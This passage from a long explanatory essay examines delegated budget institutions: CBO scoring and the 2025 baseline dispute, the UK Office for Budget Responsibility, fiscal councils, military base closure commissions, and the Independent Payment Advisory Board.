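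The estimated savings helped the bill because the Senate's rules concerned only the budget. The coverage estimate had no legal effect, but it hurt the bill's chances. In June the CBO estimated that the Senate's version would leave 22 million more people uninsured. Senator Susan Collins of Maine cited the analysis when she announced she would vote against taking up the bill, and Republican leaders postponed the vote. A narrower repeal failed in July by 49 votes to 51. The estimates don't fully explain that result, since Senator John McCain, who cast the deciding vote, objected largely to the rushed process.

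The coverage estimates were also less certain than they appeared in the debate. The government's Medicare actuaries expected the House bill to leave about 13 million more people uninsured, while the CBO estimated 23 million. Much of the CBO's figure came from ending the penalty for going without insurance, and in 2018 the office cut its estimate of that penalty's effect by about a third. Some House Republicans had tried to abolish the CBO division that writes cost estimates, but the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

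### The 2025 baseline dispute

A score also depends on the baseline. Suppose a tax cut worth $400 billion a year is about to expire, and Congress extends it for ten years. The extension costs $4 trillion against a current-law baseline, which assumes the cut will expire on schedule, and nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes it will continue.

In 2025, many of the tax cuts Congress had passed in 2017 were about to expire, and Republicans wrote a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to make most of them permanent. By statute, the CBO's baseline generally assumes that temporary tax cuts will expire as scheduled. Senator Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, adopted a current-policy baseline instead, and the CBO produced estimates using both baselines.

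| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part of the Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Cuts $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill, late June | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Cuts $508 billion |
| Law as enacted | Adds $3.4 trillion | Cuts $366 billion |

The first row comes from the CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), the second from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and the third from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*. The gap is about $3.8 trillion in every row, roughly the cost of continuing the old tax cuts.

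On the current-law figures, the bill could not have passed by a simple majority in that form. The budget plan allowed the Finance Committee's part to add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits, and the Byrd rule barred it from adding anything after 2034. In a letter to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, the CBO confirmed that on its own baseline this part of the bill would break both limits.

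Graham relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, which Congress added in 1990. As reprinted in Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, it requires each chamber to enforce its budget limits using estimates from its own Budget Committee. The CBO had therefore never had final authority over the estimates, and its numbers carried force because committee chairmen usually chose to use them.

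The majority leader, John Thune, raised a point of order on June 29 to establish that Graham could set the baseline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry 'hypocrisy'* (2025). The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* reported that the presiding officer would not sustain any budgetary objection unless Graham found a violation. The next day the Senate voted 53–47 to uphold the ruling that the bill did not break the limit on later deficits, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025). Overturning the ruling would have taken 60 votes, so the threshold that normally stops a bare majority from setting aside the Byrd rule made it harder for the minority to challenge the chairman's baseline.

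Republicans reasonably argued that nobody's tax bill falls when an existing rate continues, and that the CBO already assumes many large spending programs will continue after their legal authority expires. But in 2017 Congress had counted only eight years of the household tax cuts, which helped that law fit its own limits. If the extension is then counted as free, no estimate used to enforce the rules ever includes the cost of the later years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, called current law the more appropriate baseline in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*. The CBO still published the unwelcome figure, so voters could learn the bill's cost by the usual measure even though that measure no longer counted in the Senate.

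### Bills written to suit the estimate

Lawmakers were writing bills to fit official cost estimates long before 2025. Congress set its entire 2001 tax cut to expire at the end of 2010 to satisfy the Byrd rule. The law abolished the estate tax for 2010 alone and restored it in 2011, so a family's tax bill could depend on whether a relative died in December or January.

The ten-year window also favors programs that collect money early and spend it later. The Affordable Care Act included a voluntary insurance program for long-term care that would have collected premiums for five years before paying benefits. The CBO accurately scored it as saving about $70 billion in the first decade. The Obama administration abandoned the program in 2011 because it could not find a way to make it pay for itself in the long run, and Congress later repealed it.

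The 2025 law used expiry dates again, for example on its tax breaks for tips and overtime. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits. Under the precedent Graham set, a later Congress could extend them permanently and count most of the cost as zero.

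The rules also restrain Congress somewhat. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress could cut the corporate tax rate permanently in 2017 because it paired the cut with other changes that raised enough revenue. It did not find enough to offset the household tax cuts, so those were set to expire. Expiry dates make tax law harder to plan around, but they also mean Congress must vote again to keep the cuts, and until 2025 an extension was counted as a new cost.

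### The Office for Budget Responsibility

British chancellors set their own borrowing rules, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) judges whether the government is on course to meet them. George Osborne created the OBR as chancellor in 2010 to take forecasting away from politicians, who had a motive to be optimistic. Most countries' fiscal bodies comment on the government's forecast or publish a rival one. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only the Belgian and Dutch bodies also produce the official forecast.

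The OBR's monopoly on official Budget forecasts is limited in law. It rests on HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which adopts the OBR's forecasts as the official ones but lets the government disagree if it explains why to Parliament, a form of comply or explain. The chancellor can also change the borrowing rules by revising the Charter and giving reasons. The OBR may not examine alternative policies or comment on whether a policy is good.

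In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, Liz Truss's new chancellor, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in what became known as the mini-budget. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast in time, but he did not commission one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England bought bonds to contain a crisis in pension funds. Within a month Truss had dismissed Kwarteng and announced her own resignation.

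The missing forecast probably added to investors' alarm, but it was only one cause. The tax cuts were large and relied on borrowing. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced selling by pension funds.

Labour responded with the UK's *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*. Before ministers announce tax or spending measures above a set size to the Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast that includes them. If it doesn't, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and estimate the cost anyway. The Charter sets the threshold at 1 percent of GDP in any year, which Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded. Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt, but the OBR can step in if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

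The Act does not stop ministers from making the announcement. An economist quoted in Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility* called the Act a "rather theatrical" promise not to repeat the mini-budget. Under the Act, a chancellor can no longer avoid a bad forecast by not requesting one, but investors and voters still have to impose any penalty.

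### The early release and a vacant chair

The OBR then damaged its own standing by setting up its website incorrectly. On November 26, 2025, outsiders found its forecast online and learned the contents of the Budget about 40 minutes early, according to the Scottish Financial Review's *OBR chair Hughes resigns after budget leak scandal* (2025). Investigators called this the "worst failure" in the OBR's history, according to PoliticsHome's *Richard Hughes Resigns As OBR Chair Over Budget Leak*. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on December 1.

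Tetlow wrote in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests* that Hughes had a fractious relationship with the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and warned that a more compliant successor would undermine the OBR's independence. To guard against this, the law requires the Treasury Committee's consent before the government can appoint or dismiss a member of the committee that runs the OBR. But the law does not prevent a long vacancy, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, while the two remaining members ran the office. The Treasury Committee approved Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor, in July 2026.

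The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records two other changes. The office now publishes its forecasts on the government's website, which is more secure, and the Treasury posted the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. Parliament also reduced the OBR's formal assessments of the borrowing rules from two a year to one. In *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), ministers attributed this change to IMF advice. The OBR still produces two forecasts a year, so between assessments an attentive reader can usually work out whether the government is at risk of missing the rules.

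The October 2026 Budget followed the normal procedure. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) notes that the office briefed the incoming chancellor on July 20 and then received more than the required ten weeks' notice. War in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and the government's margin for meeting its main borrowing rule fell by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). The OBR's summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), describes this margin as small relative to the risks around the forecast.

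A single forecasting judgment can use up such a margin. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year, which alone reduced expected tax receipts in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. Higher forecasts for wages and inflation happened to offset the loss.

Chancellors therefore adjust policy to suit the forecast, much as Congress does. In March 2025 the OBR found that planned welfare cuts would save less than ministers had claimed. Reeves quickly added further cuts and restored her margin to £9.9 billion, the same as the previous autumn. She had to drop much of the package that summer after Labour MPs rebelled. For more than a decade, chancellors also promised that fuel duty would rise with inflation in later years. The OBR had to count the revenue because the rise was official policy, but each year the chancellor froze the tax again.

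Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, blames the system. Its main signal is a small difference between two very large forecasts, so it swings at random, and governments absorb the swings by starting and stopping investment projects. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blames chancellors for choosing to operate on "razor-thin margins". Hillier is right that a larger margin would make each revision matter less, but every chancellor faces pressure to spend the margin, and a rule that works only if the chancellor resists does not solve that problem. The committee rejected fundamental reform and proposed an additional ten-year forecast, which might give more credit for long-term investment but would be even less certain.

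### Fiscal councils in other countries

The International Monetary Fund's dataset lists 51 fiscal councils, its term for these independent bodies, in 49 countries at the end of 2021. Many are in Europe, where the debt crisis of the early 2010s led the EU to require them. Euro area governments must base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. EU rules revised in 2024 also require governments to follow certain council assessments or explain publicly within two months why they have not.

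Hungary replaced its first fiscal council with one that had far more legal power but much less capacity to assess whether a budget was sound. The first council began work in 2009 under George Kopits, a former IMF official, with a professional staff to produce forecasts. After it criticized the new government's budget plans in 2010, the governing majority in parliament cut off the money for its staff. The new council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president. The constitution adopted in 2011 gave it a veto over the budget while public debt exceeds half of GDP, but it vetoed no budget in its first decade.

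### Forecast bias and fiscal outcomes

One argument for independent budget forecasts is that governments' own forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts in 33 countries overestimated budget balances on average by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms. He recommended Chile's approach, in which panels of outside experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend growth, and the government must use their estimates to calculate how much it can spend.

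Independence removes a motive for optimism but doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The OBR acknowledges that its forecasts for 2023–24 tended to overestimate growth and underestimate inflation, which led it to underestimate borrowing significantly. Much of the error came from the pandemic and the energy crisis, which a government forecaster would also have missed.

Evidence that councils improve budgets is weaker. Debrun and Kinda (2014) found that having a council made no clear difference on its own, but countries whose councils had legal independence, a public voice and a role in monitoring budget rules tended to have stronger budget balances and more accurate forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that EU countries with councils produced more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. The Resolution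 Foundation's *The OBR* cites academic studies that link fiscal councils to lower government borrowing costs.

These comparisons can't easily separate the effect of a council from the kind of government that creates one. Sweden had already spent a decade cutting its debt when it set up its council in 2007. A government that wants to control borrowing may welcome a council and would have borrowed less even without one. The link with strong, independent councils has the same weakness, because a careless government is more likely to create a weak council, or to do what Hungary's did. The EU's requirement helps a little, since it made reluctant governments create councils too. But it came with new budget rules and at a time of pressure from worried lenders, either of which could have improved budgets without any council.

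## Military base closure lists and all-or-nothing votes

Members of Congress still write the bill and can amend it line by line after the Congressional Budget Office publishes an unwelcome estimate. They have several times given up that power over military base closures. Under Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC, an independent commission finalizes a list of bases to close or shrink, and the whole list takes effect unless Congress rejects all of it.

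Congress turned to all-or-nothing votes on lists of bases because it could not close bases one at a time. Suppose closing a base would save $100 million a year but eliminate 5,000 jobs in the surrounding district. The saving is worth about 30 cents to each American, so hardly anyone will campaign for it, while the district's representative may lose an election over the jobs. That representative can offer to vote to protect other members' bases if they vote to protect this one. If enough members make such trades, every base stays open, including those that most of Congress would like to close.

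Members of Congress also suspected presidents of using closures to reward friends and punish opponents. In 1977, after the Pentagon had shut many bases left over from World War II, Congress required it to study each large closure at length and report before going ahead. Opponents could challenge the studies in court. Almost no domestic bases closed between 1976 and 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*.

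### The 1990 procedure

Congress first tried a commission in 1988, and the secretary of defense appointed its members. Its list took effect, but the Congressional Research Service records complaints of partisanship in the choice of bases. Under the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, the president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. For the 2005 round, congressional leaders of both parties could suggest six of the nine commissioners.

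The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) describes how the closure list is drawn up. The Pentagon prepares a long-term plan of the forces it will need and judges its bases against published criteria. The secretary of defense then sends the commission a list of proposed closures and "realignments", which move units or work from one base to another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks the data. The commissioners visit bases and hold public hearings. They may change the list only where the secretary has departed substantially from the plan or the criteria, and they must meet extra conditions to add a base. In 2005 they removed a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine from the list.

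The president must accept the commission's list whole or return it with objections. The commission can then revise it, but if the president doesn't approve a list by the deadline, the round ends and nothing closes. Once the president approves, Congress has 45 days to enact a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution covers the entire list and members can't amend it, so they can't trade favors to save individual bases. If Congress doesn't act, the Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

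A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president who has just approved a list will probably veto a resolution against it. Opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators can save a list that most of Congress dislikes.

Neither chamber has ever passed a disapproval resolution, so no list has needed that protection. In October 2005 the House rejected one by 324 votes to 85. Yet in May 2004, before anybody knew which bases the Pentagon would choose, the House had voted 259 to 162 to delay the same round until 2007, according to another report by the Congressional Research Service. Some members may have wanted a delay only because the country was at war, but the timing of the votes probably mattered too. Before a list appears, every member with a base nearby has reason to worry that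 it will close. Afterward, most of them know that their bases are safe and have little reason to oppose the list on behalf of the minority whose bases are on it.

A president can approve a list and still weaken its effect. In 1995 the commission voted to close large Air Force maintenance depots in California and Texas, two states that mattered for President Clinton's reelection. Clinton approved the list but proposed that private contractors do the work at the same sites, which would preserve many of the jobs. Republicans accused him of politicizing the process, and Congress refused to authorize another round for the rest of his presidency.

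Communities that lose their bases have almost no recourse in court. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that the defense secretary and the commission had broken the 1990 Act's procedural rules. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the claim. The Court reasoned that the secretary's and the commission's reports were not reviewable because only the president's approval directly affected the bases. The president's decision was not reviewable either, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover presidents and the 1990 Act let the president approve or reject a list for any reason, even if the secretary or the commission had broken the rules in preparing it.

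This reasoning fits poorly with how the procedure works, since the president can't choose among the bases. The Court called that immaterial. Three years later, in *Bennett v. Spear*, it let ranchers challenge a biological opinion that an agency was technically free to ignore. Justice Souter, writing for four justices in *Dalton*, had given a more convincing reason. He argued that Congress had meant to exclude the courts, because a judge who removed one base from a list would undo the political bargain behind all the others.

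### Who controls the proposal

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of take-it-or-leave-it votes, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. For example, the possible outcomes might lie on a line, with the legislature's ideal at 0, the commission's ideal at −8 and the result of refusing at 6. The legislature will accept any proposal from −6 to 6, since each is at least as close to its ideal as the result of refusing. It would refuse −8, so the commission proposes −6 and gets it, assuming the legislature accepts when it is indifferent. If the legislature could amend the proposal, it would change it to 0.

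Suppose 106 bases are open, Congress would like to keep 100, and the commission would like to keep 92. The commission proposes to keep 94. Congress accepts because 94 is as close to 100 as 106 is, so twelve bases close instead of the six Congress wanted to close.

In the model, the commission prevails because it controls what Congress votes on. The model does not assume that the commission is better informed than Congress, so a proposer who knew nothing about bases would gain the same advantage. An all-or-nothing vote therefore gives the commission agenda power as well as drawing on its expertise.

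The commission's advantage grows as the fallback gets worse for Congress. If 101 bases were open, the commission could not get Congress to go below 99, but if 110 were open, it could get Congress down to 92. Romer and Rosenthal later studied school budget votes in Oregon, where an old formula set a district's budget if voters rejected the school board's proposal. Their results suggested that boards could win larger budgets where the fallback was very low.

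The president's veto gives the commission even more power. Suppose the commission wants to keep 92 of 106 bases, while the president and 34 senators want to keep 98. The president and these senators prefer 92 to 106, since 92 is six away from their ideal and 106 is eight away. The president will approve the commission's list and veto any resolution against it, and the 34 senators will uphold the veto. The commission gets its list even if everyone else in Congress wants to keep 100 bases and would rather keep all 106 than go down to 92.

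The real commissions have less freedom than this because they start from the Pentagon's list and need a reason to depart from it. The Pentagon therefore controls much of the agenda, and in 2005 it used that control to do more than close surplus bases.

### Closures, costs and savings

The table gives the Pentagon's figures for the first four rounds, as they appear in the EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013). For the 2005 round, the closures and minor actions also come from the EPA document, but the costs and savings come from GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012). The dollar amounts are not all adjusted to the same year.

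| Round | Major closures | Minor closures and realignments | One-time cost | Yearly savings afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 23 | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1991 | 26 | 32 | $5.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1993 | 28 | 123 | $7.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1995 | 27 | 57 | $6.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2005 | 25 | 757 | $35.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

The first four rounds did what Congress had asked. GAO's *Military Base Closures* cites Pentagon estimates that they had saved a net $28.9 billion by 2003 and would save about $7 billion a year after that. GAO's auditors thought the savings were substantial but the estimates imprecise.

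GAO found that the 2005 round's one-time costs rose from the $21 billion the commission expected to $35.1 billion, mostly because the Pentagon added new buildings and enlarged others after the list took effect. Replacing the Walter Reed military hospital in Washington cost $2.7 billion instead of $1 billion, partly because Congress decided in 2008 that the new facilities should be "world-class". GAO also recalculated the round's 20-year net value, which is discounted future savings minus upfront costs, and found that it had fallen 72 percent, from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion.

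Even that may overstate the savings. The Pentagon had counted the pay of troops at affected bases as a saving, although it planned to move many of them to other posts. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) quotes the commission's calculation that, without those savings, the Pentagon's original proposals would have cost $24.6 billion and saved $18.6 billion over 20 years. The Pentagon also claimed savings from closing Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, which stayed open because the Air Force gave it a new mission.

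This was partly because the goal had changed. The earlier rounds followed the Cold War, when the armed forces were shrinking and the Pentagon wanted to save money. In 2005 the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon wanted to reorganize its forces and get the services to share bases. Congress had required by law that military value come before cost. A Pentagon official later acknowledged that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings.

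The commission approved 30 recommendations that it expected to lose money over 20 years, and by 2012 GAO put the number at 75 out of 182. Some of these may have been worth the money for military reasons. But Congress never voted on any of them separately, so a member who wanted the profitable closures had to accept the money-losing moves as well. Agenda power lets whoever writes a list bundle items this way, even when an expert has endorsed every one.

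### No round since 2005

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in every budget request for the fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time. Senator James Inhofe, a senior Republican, called the last request "a bad idea" (Gould, *Inhofe*, 2017). A spending law for 2019 barred the Pentagon from using its money to plan a round. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had made no further request by May 2025.

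Members of Congress often cite the cost of the 2005 round in opposing a new one, and they also have reason to doubt the case for it. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the method too weak to support a reasonable estimate. The Pentagon's reports since then have given no overall percentage. In a 2020 report, it pointed out that having 20 percent spare space in each of 14 battalion headquarters doesn't create room for another battalion.

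In May 2025 Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, proposed a new round of closures that would give savings as much weight as military value. It estimates that a round as large as the earlier ones would save $2.7 billion a year. It also found that over the decade after the 2005 round, unemployment in counties with major closures fell on average by more than the change in the national rate. But it says many members of Congress fear that voters will punish them just for authorizing a round. The procedure shields members from blame for the list, but they authorize the round by an ordinary vote, when any base could still be chosen.

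The House Armed Services Committee's readiness panel included no new round of base closures in its part of the 2027 defense bill. The only provision under base closure in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* authorizes funds for existing closure work. *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* (Bennet, 2026) describes an alternative the Pentagon proposed in August, which would let it sell military property directly and spend the proceeds on priorities such as missile defense. The Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees 14 days before each sale. That would give Congress less time than the 1990 Act does, and no independent commission would check the Pentagon's choices.

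Members of Congress still defend their bases one at a time. In June 2026, House members moved to stop the Pentagon from closing or cutting military hospitals and clinics (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). The same month, Rep. Alford's office wrote a letter objecting to reports that the Army might gradually move basic training out of Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invited governors to compete for a new base that would house up to 25,000 service members (Chu, 2026, *Trump Pentagon launches competition for America's next great military base*).

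### Attempts to copy the procedure

Base closure suited an all-or-nothing vote unusually well. In the early rounds, nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many bases. The commissioners could judge each base's runways, training land and running costs against published criteria. They could also recommend closures in a single package that left most districts unharmed.

The federal budget has none of these advantages. Both parties say they want smaller deficits, but they disagree about whether to raise taxes or cut spending, and no technical criterion can rank a tax increase against a cut in pensions. A package large enough to matter would also hurt voters in every district. In January 2010 a bill to create a budget commission, with guaranteed votes in Congress on its plan, won 53 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Several senators who had sponsored the bill voted against it. President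 Obama then set up a commission by executive order, under Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, which needed 14 of its 18 members to endorse a plan. Only 11 did. (Congress also borrowed from the base closure procedure that year for a board to restrain Medicare spending.)

In 2011 Congress tried again with a committee of 12 of its own members, six from each party. Both chambers had to vote on any plan it proposed without amendments. If no plan passed, automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion over a decade would follow. That threat should have made a wider range of proposals acceptable, but the committee had no single proposer who could exploit it. Neither party's members would accept the other's terms, and the committee gave up that November without proposing anything. Congress later softened the automatic cuts several times. Both budget schemes also lacked the default that protects a base closure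 list, since a plan needed majorities in both chambers to take effect.

A 2018 law on reorganizing veterans' hospitals and clinics copied the base closure procedure much more closely, including its default. In March 2022, the Department of Veterans Affairs proposed closing some facilities and building others. The president had to nominate a commission to review the proposals, and the Senate had to confirm its members. That June, a bipartisan group of senators announced that they would not support the nominees. The commission never met, so Congress never had to vote on a list.

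## The Independent Payment Advisory Board and automatic Medicare cuts

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Congress decides how it pays doctors, hospitals and insurers, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission can only recommend changes to those payments. Section 3403 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a stronger body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board. A forecast would trigger the board's process for proposing savings, and its proposals would take effect unless Congress enacted equal savings of its own, the same kind of default that protects a base closure list. No president ever nominated a member, the board never made a proposal, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

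The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* traces the idea for the board to earlier plans, including former senator Tom Daschle's proposal for a health board modeled on the Federal Reserve. Supporters thought appointed experts with long terms could make cuts that members of Congress, lobbied by doctors and hospitals, would not.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the president would nominate the 15 members of the board, consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress on 12 of them, and the Senate would confirm them. Members would serve six-year terms and hold no other job, and people who provide or manage Medicare services could not form a majority. The president could dismiss a member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

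### From a forecast to a cut

Each cycle ran over three calendar years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 30, year 1 | Medicare's chief actuary compares projected spending growth with a target |
| September 1, year 1 | If growth exceeds the target, the board sends a draft proposal to the health secretary and the payment commission |
| January 15, year 2 | The board sends its proposal to Congress and the president |
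| January 25, year 2 | If the board has sent nothing, the health secretary sends the president a proposal instead |
| April 1, year 2 | Deadline for congressional committees to finish work on the bill |
| August 15, year 2 | The secretary puts the proposal into effect unless Congress has enacted equal savings |
| January 1, year 3 | The last of the new payment rates begin |

The trigger compared two averages over five years: the two years before the calculation, the current year and the two years after. Let g be the average yearly growth in Medicare spending per person, after subtracting the premiums that patients pay, and let t be the target. For calculations made through 2017, t was halfway between general inflation and medical inflation. From 2018 it was the growth of GDP per person plus one percentage point. If g was higher than t, the board had to save at least

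S = M × the smaller of (g − t) and the cap,

where M is projected Medicare spending in year 2. The cap was 0.5 percent for savings in 2015, 1 percent for 2016, 1.25 percent for 2017 and 1.5 percent from 2018 on.

The agency that runs Medicare published the actuary's calculations. In the one from July 2017, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2017) gave these figures:

| Yearly growth | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Average |
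|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending per person | 2.03% | 1.11% | 0.44% | 1.51% | 5.72% | 2.14% |
| General prices | 0.12% | 1.24% | 2.20% | 3.01% | 2.65% | 1.84% |
| Medical prices | 2.63% | 3.94% | 4.11% | 4.62% | 4.26% | 3.91% |

The target was halfway between 1.84 and 3.91 percent, or 2.87 percent after rounding. Growth of 2.14 percent was below that target, so the process ended there for the year.

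If growth had averaged 3.5 percent instead, and projected Medicare spending had been $600 billion, the excess would have been 0.63 percentage points. The board would have had to find savings of about $3.8 billion for 2019. If growth had averaged 5 percent, the excess would have been 2.13 percentage points, but the cap would have limited the required savings to 1.5 percent of spending, or $9 billion.

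The law also barred the board from proposing to ration care, raise revenue or premiums, increase what patients pay for treatment, restrict benefits or change who qualifies. Until 2020 the board could not cut payments to hospitals, hospices and some other providers whose payment increases the 2010 Act had already reduced. The Congressional Research Service calculated that these exempt providers received about 37 percent of Medicare's benefit payments in 2009. At that share, saving 1.5 percent of all Medicare spending would have required cutting about 2.4 percent from payments to everyone else, mainly doctors, nursing homes, and private health and drug plans.

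### Congress's options and the secretary's power

Congress could amend the board's proposal item by item, which it cannot do with a base closure list, but the total savings had to stay the same. A lobby that wanted to escape a cut would have needed to persuade Congress to cut someone else's payments. To settle for smaller savings, Congress would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to waive the rules, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The law also barred courts from reviewing how the secretary carried out a proposal.

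Senators can disable an ordinary commission by refusing to confirm its members, as they did with the commission on veterans' hospitals. Refusing to confirm the board's members would not have stopped cuts to Medicare, because the health secretary had to write the proposal if the board did not. The secretary is a single political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will, so leaving the board empty would have given the president more control over the cuts, without the experts, the bipartisan consultation or the members' protection from removal.

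Democrats wrote this rule under President Obama, and some came to regret it after President Trump took office. In 2017 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a repeal bill called the Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act.

### Entrenchment

The 2010 Congress tried to make the procedure hard for later Congresses to undo. The law barred both chambers from considering any bill that would change these provisions or replace the board's recommendations with ones that saved less. The Senate could waive these rules only by a three-fifths vote.

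The law gave Congress one opportunity to abolish the board. A member had to introduce a joint resolution, whose title and text the law prescribed word for word, by February 1, 2017. Three-fifths of all members of each chamber had to vote for it, and it had to become law by August 15. The board would then have lasted another year.

One clause required the secretary to carry out a proposal unless Congress had enacted equal savings "and", from 2020, had also passed the 2017 resolution. Read literally, this meant that if Congress missed the window for passing the resolution, it could never again substitute its own savings. The Congressional Research Service treated either condition as enough to release the secretary from this duty, which is probably what the drafters meant.

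These protections were weaker than they looked, because either chamber could change the rules behind them at any time. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and the law itself acknowledged this power. Hahn, Davis and Liu (2017), in *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*, report that the House switched off the special procedures on the opening day of three successive Congresses, in 2013, 2015 and 2017. A later Congress could also repeal the whole section with an ordinary law, if the bill could get past the Senate's rules.

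### Eight years without a proposal

When the Act passed, the trigger looked almost certain to be met. The chief actuary had applied the formula to the previous 25 years and found that Medicare spending growth had stayed below the target in only four. The Congressional Budget Office expected the board to save $15.5 billion from 2015 to 2019.

Growth in Medicare spending then slowed sharply. By March 2011 the budget office expected no savings from the board over the next decade. In the first official calculation, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2013) put growth at 1.46 percent, against a target of 3.04 percent. The 2016 result was much closer, with growth of about 2.2 percent against a target of about 2.3 percent, according to Hahn and colleagues. That year Medicare's trustees predicted that spending growth would exceed the target in 2017. A year later they moved the date to 2021,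 because spending had grown more slowly than expected and the formula was about to change.

The board never had any members. Hahn and colleagues say no president nominated any because nothing had triggered the process. This can't be the whole explanation, since the law also required the board to publish a yearly report on health costs and quality from 2014, whatever the actuary found. The jobs were unattractive too, because they were full-time, paid $165,300 a year at 2011 rates and might disappear after 2017. Congress repeatedly cancelled the board's $15 million annual budget, according to the House Committee on Ways and Means' *Protecting Seniors Access to Medicare Act* (2017).

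Opponents had meanwhile gone to court, where Eric Novack, an Arizona surgeon, argued that Congress had delegated its lawmaking power to the board without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Medicare provided about 12.5 percent of his practice's payments for patient care, according to Willamette Law Online's *Coons v. Lew* (2014), and he feared that the board would reduce them. A district court rejected his argument. In *Coons v. Lew* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set that ruling aside and ordered the lower court to dismiss the claim as premature, because any harm to Novack depended on events that might never happen. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015. A lawyer for the challengers said they would return once the board acted, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Court Declines Medicare Payment Board Challenge*, but the courts never settled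 whether the board was constitutional.

Members of both parties introduced the prescribed resolution in time for the 2017 window, but Congress never passed it. That November the House passed an ordinary repeal bill by 307 votes to 111. Repeal became law on February 9, 2018, as part of a bipartisan budget deal that passed the Senate by 71 votes to 28. The deal also raised limits on other government spending by $300 billion over two years, according to BioCentury's *Senate budget deal repeals IPAB* (2018).

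The budget office had estimated that repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years, although the board had never saved anything. It called the board a "one-sided bet". If Medicare's growth were equally likely to end up one point above or below the target, the board would save 1 percent in the first case and nothing in the second, or half a percent on average. The estimate did not stop the repeal, perhaps because nobody had to give up existing savings.

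### Provider lobbying, rationing and price cuts

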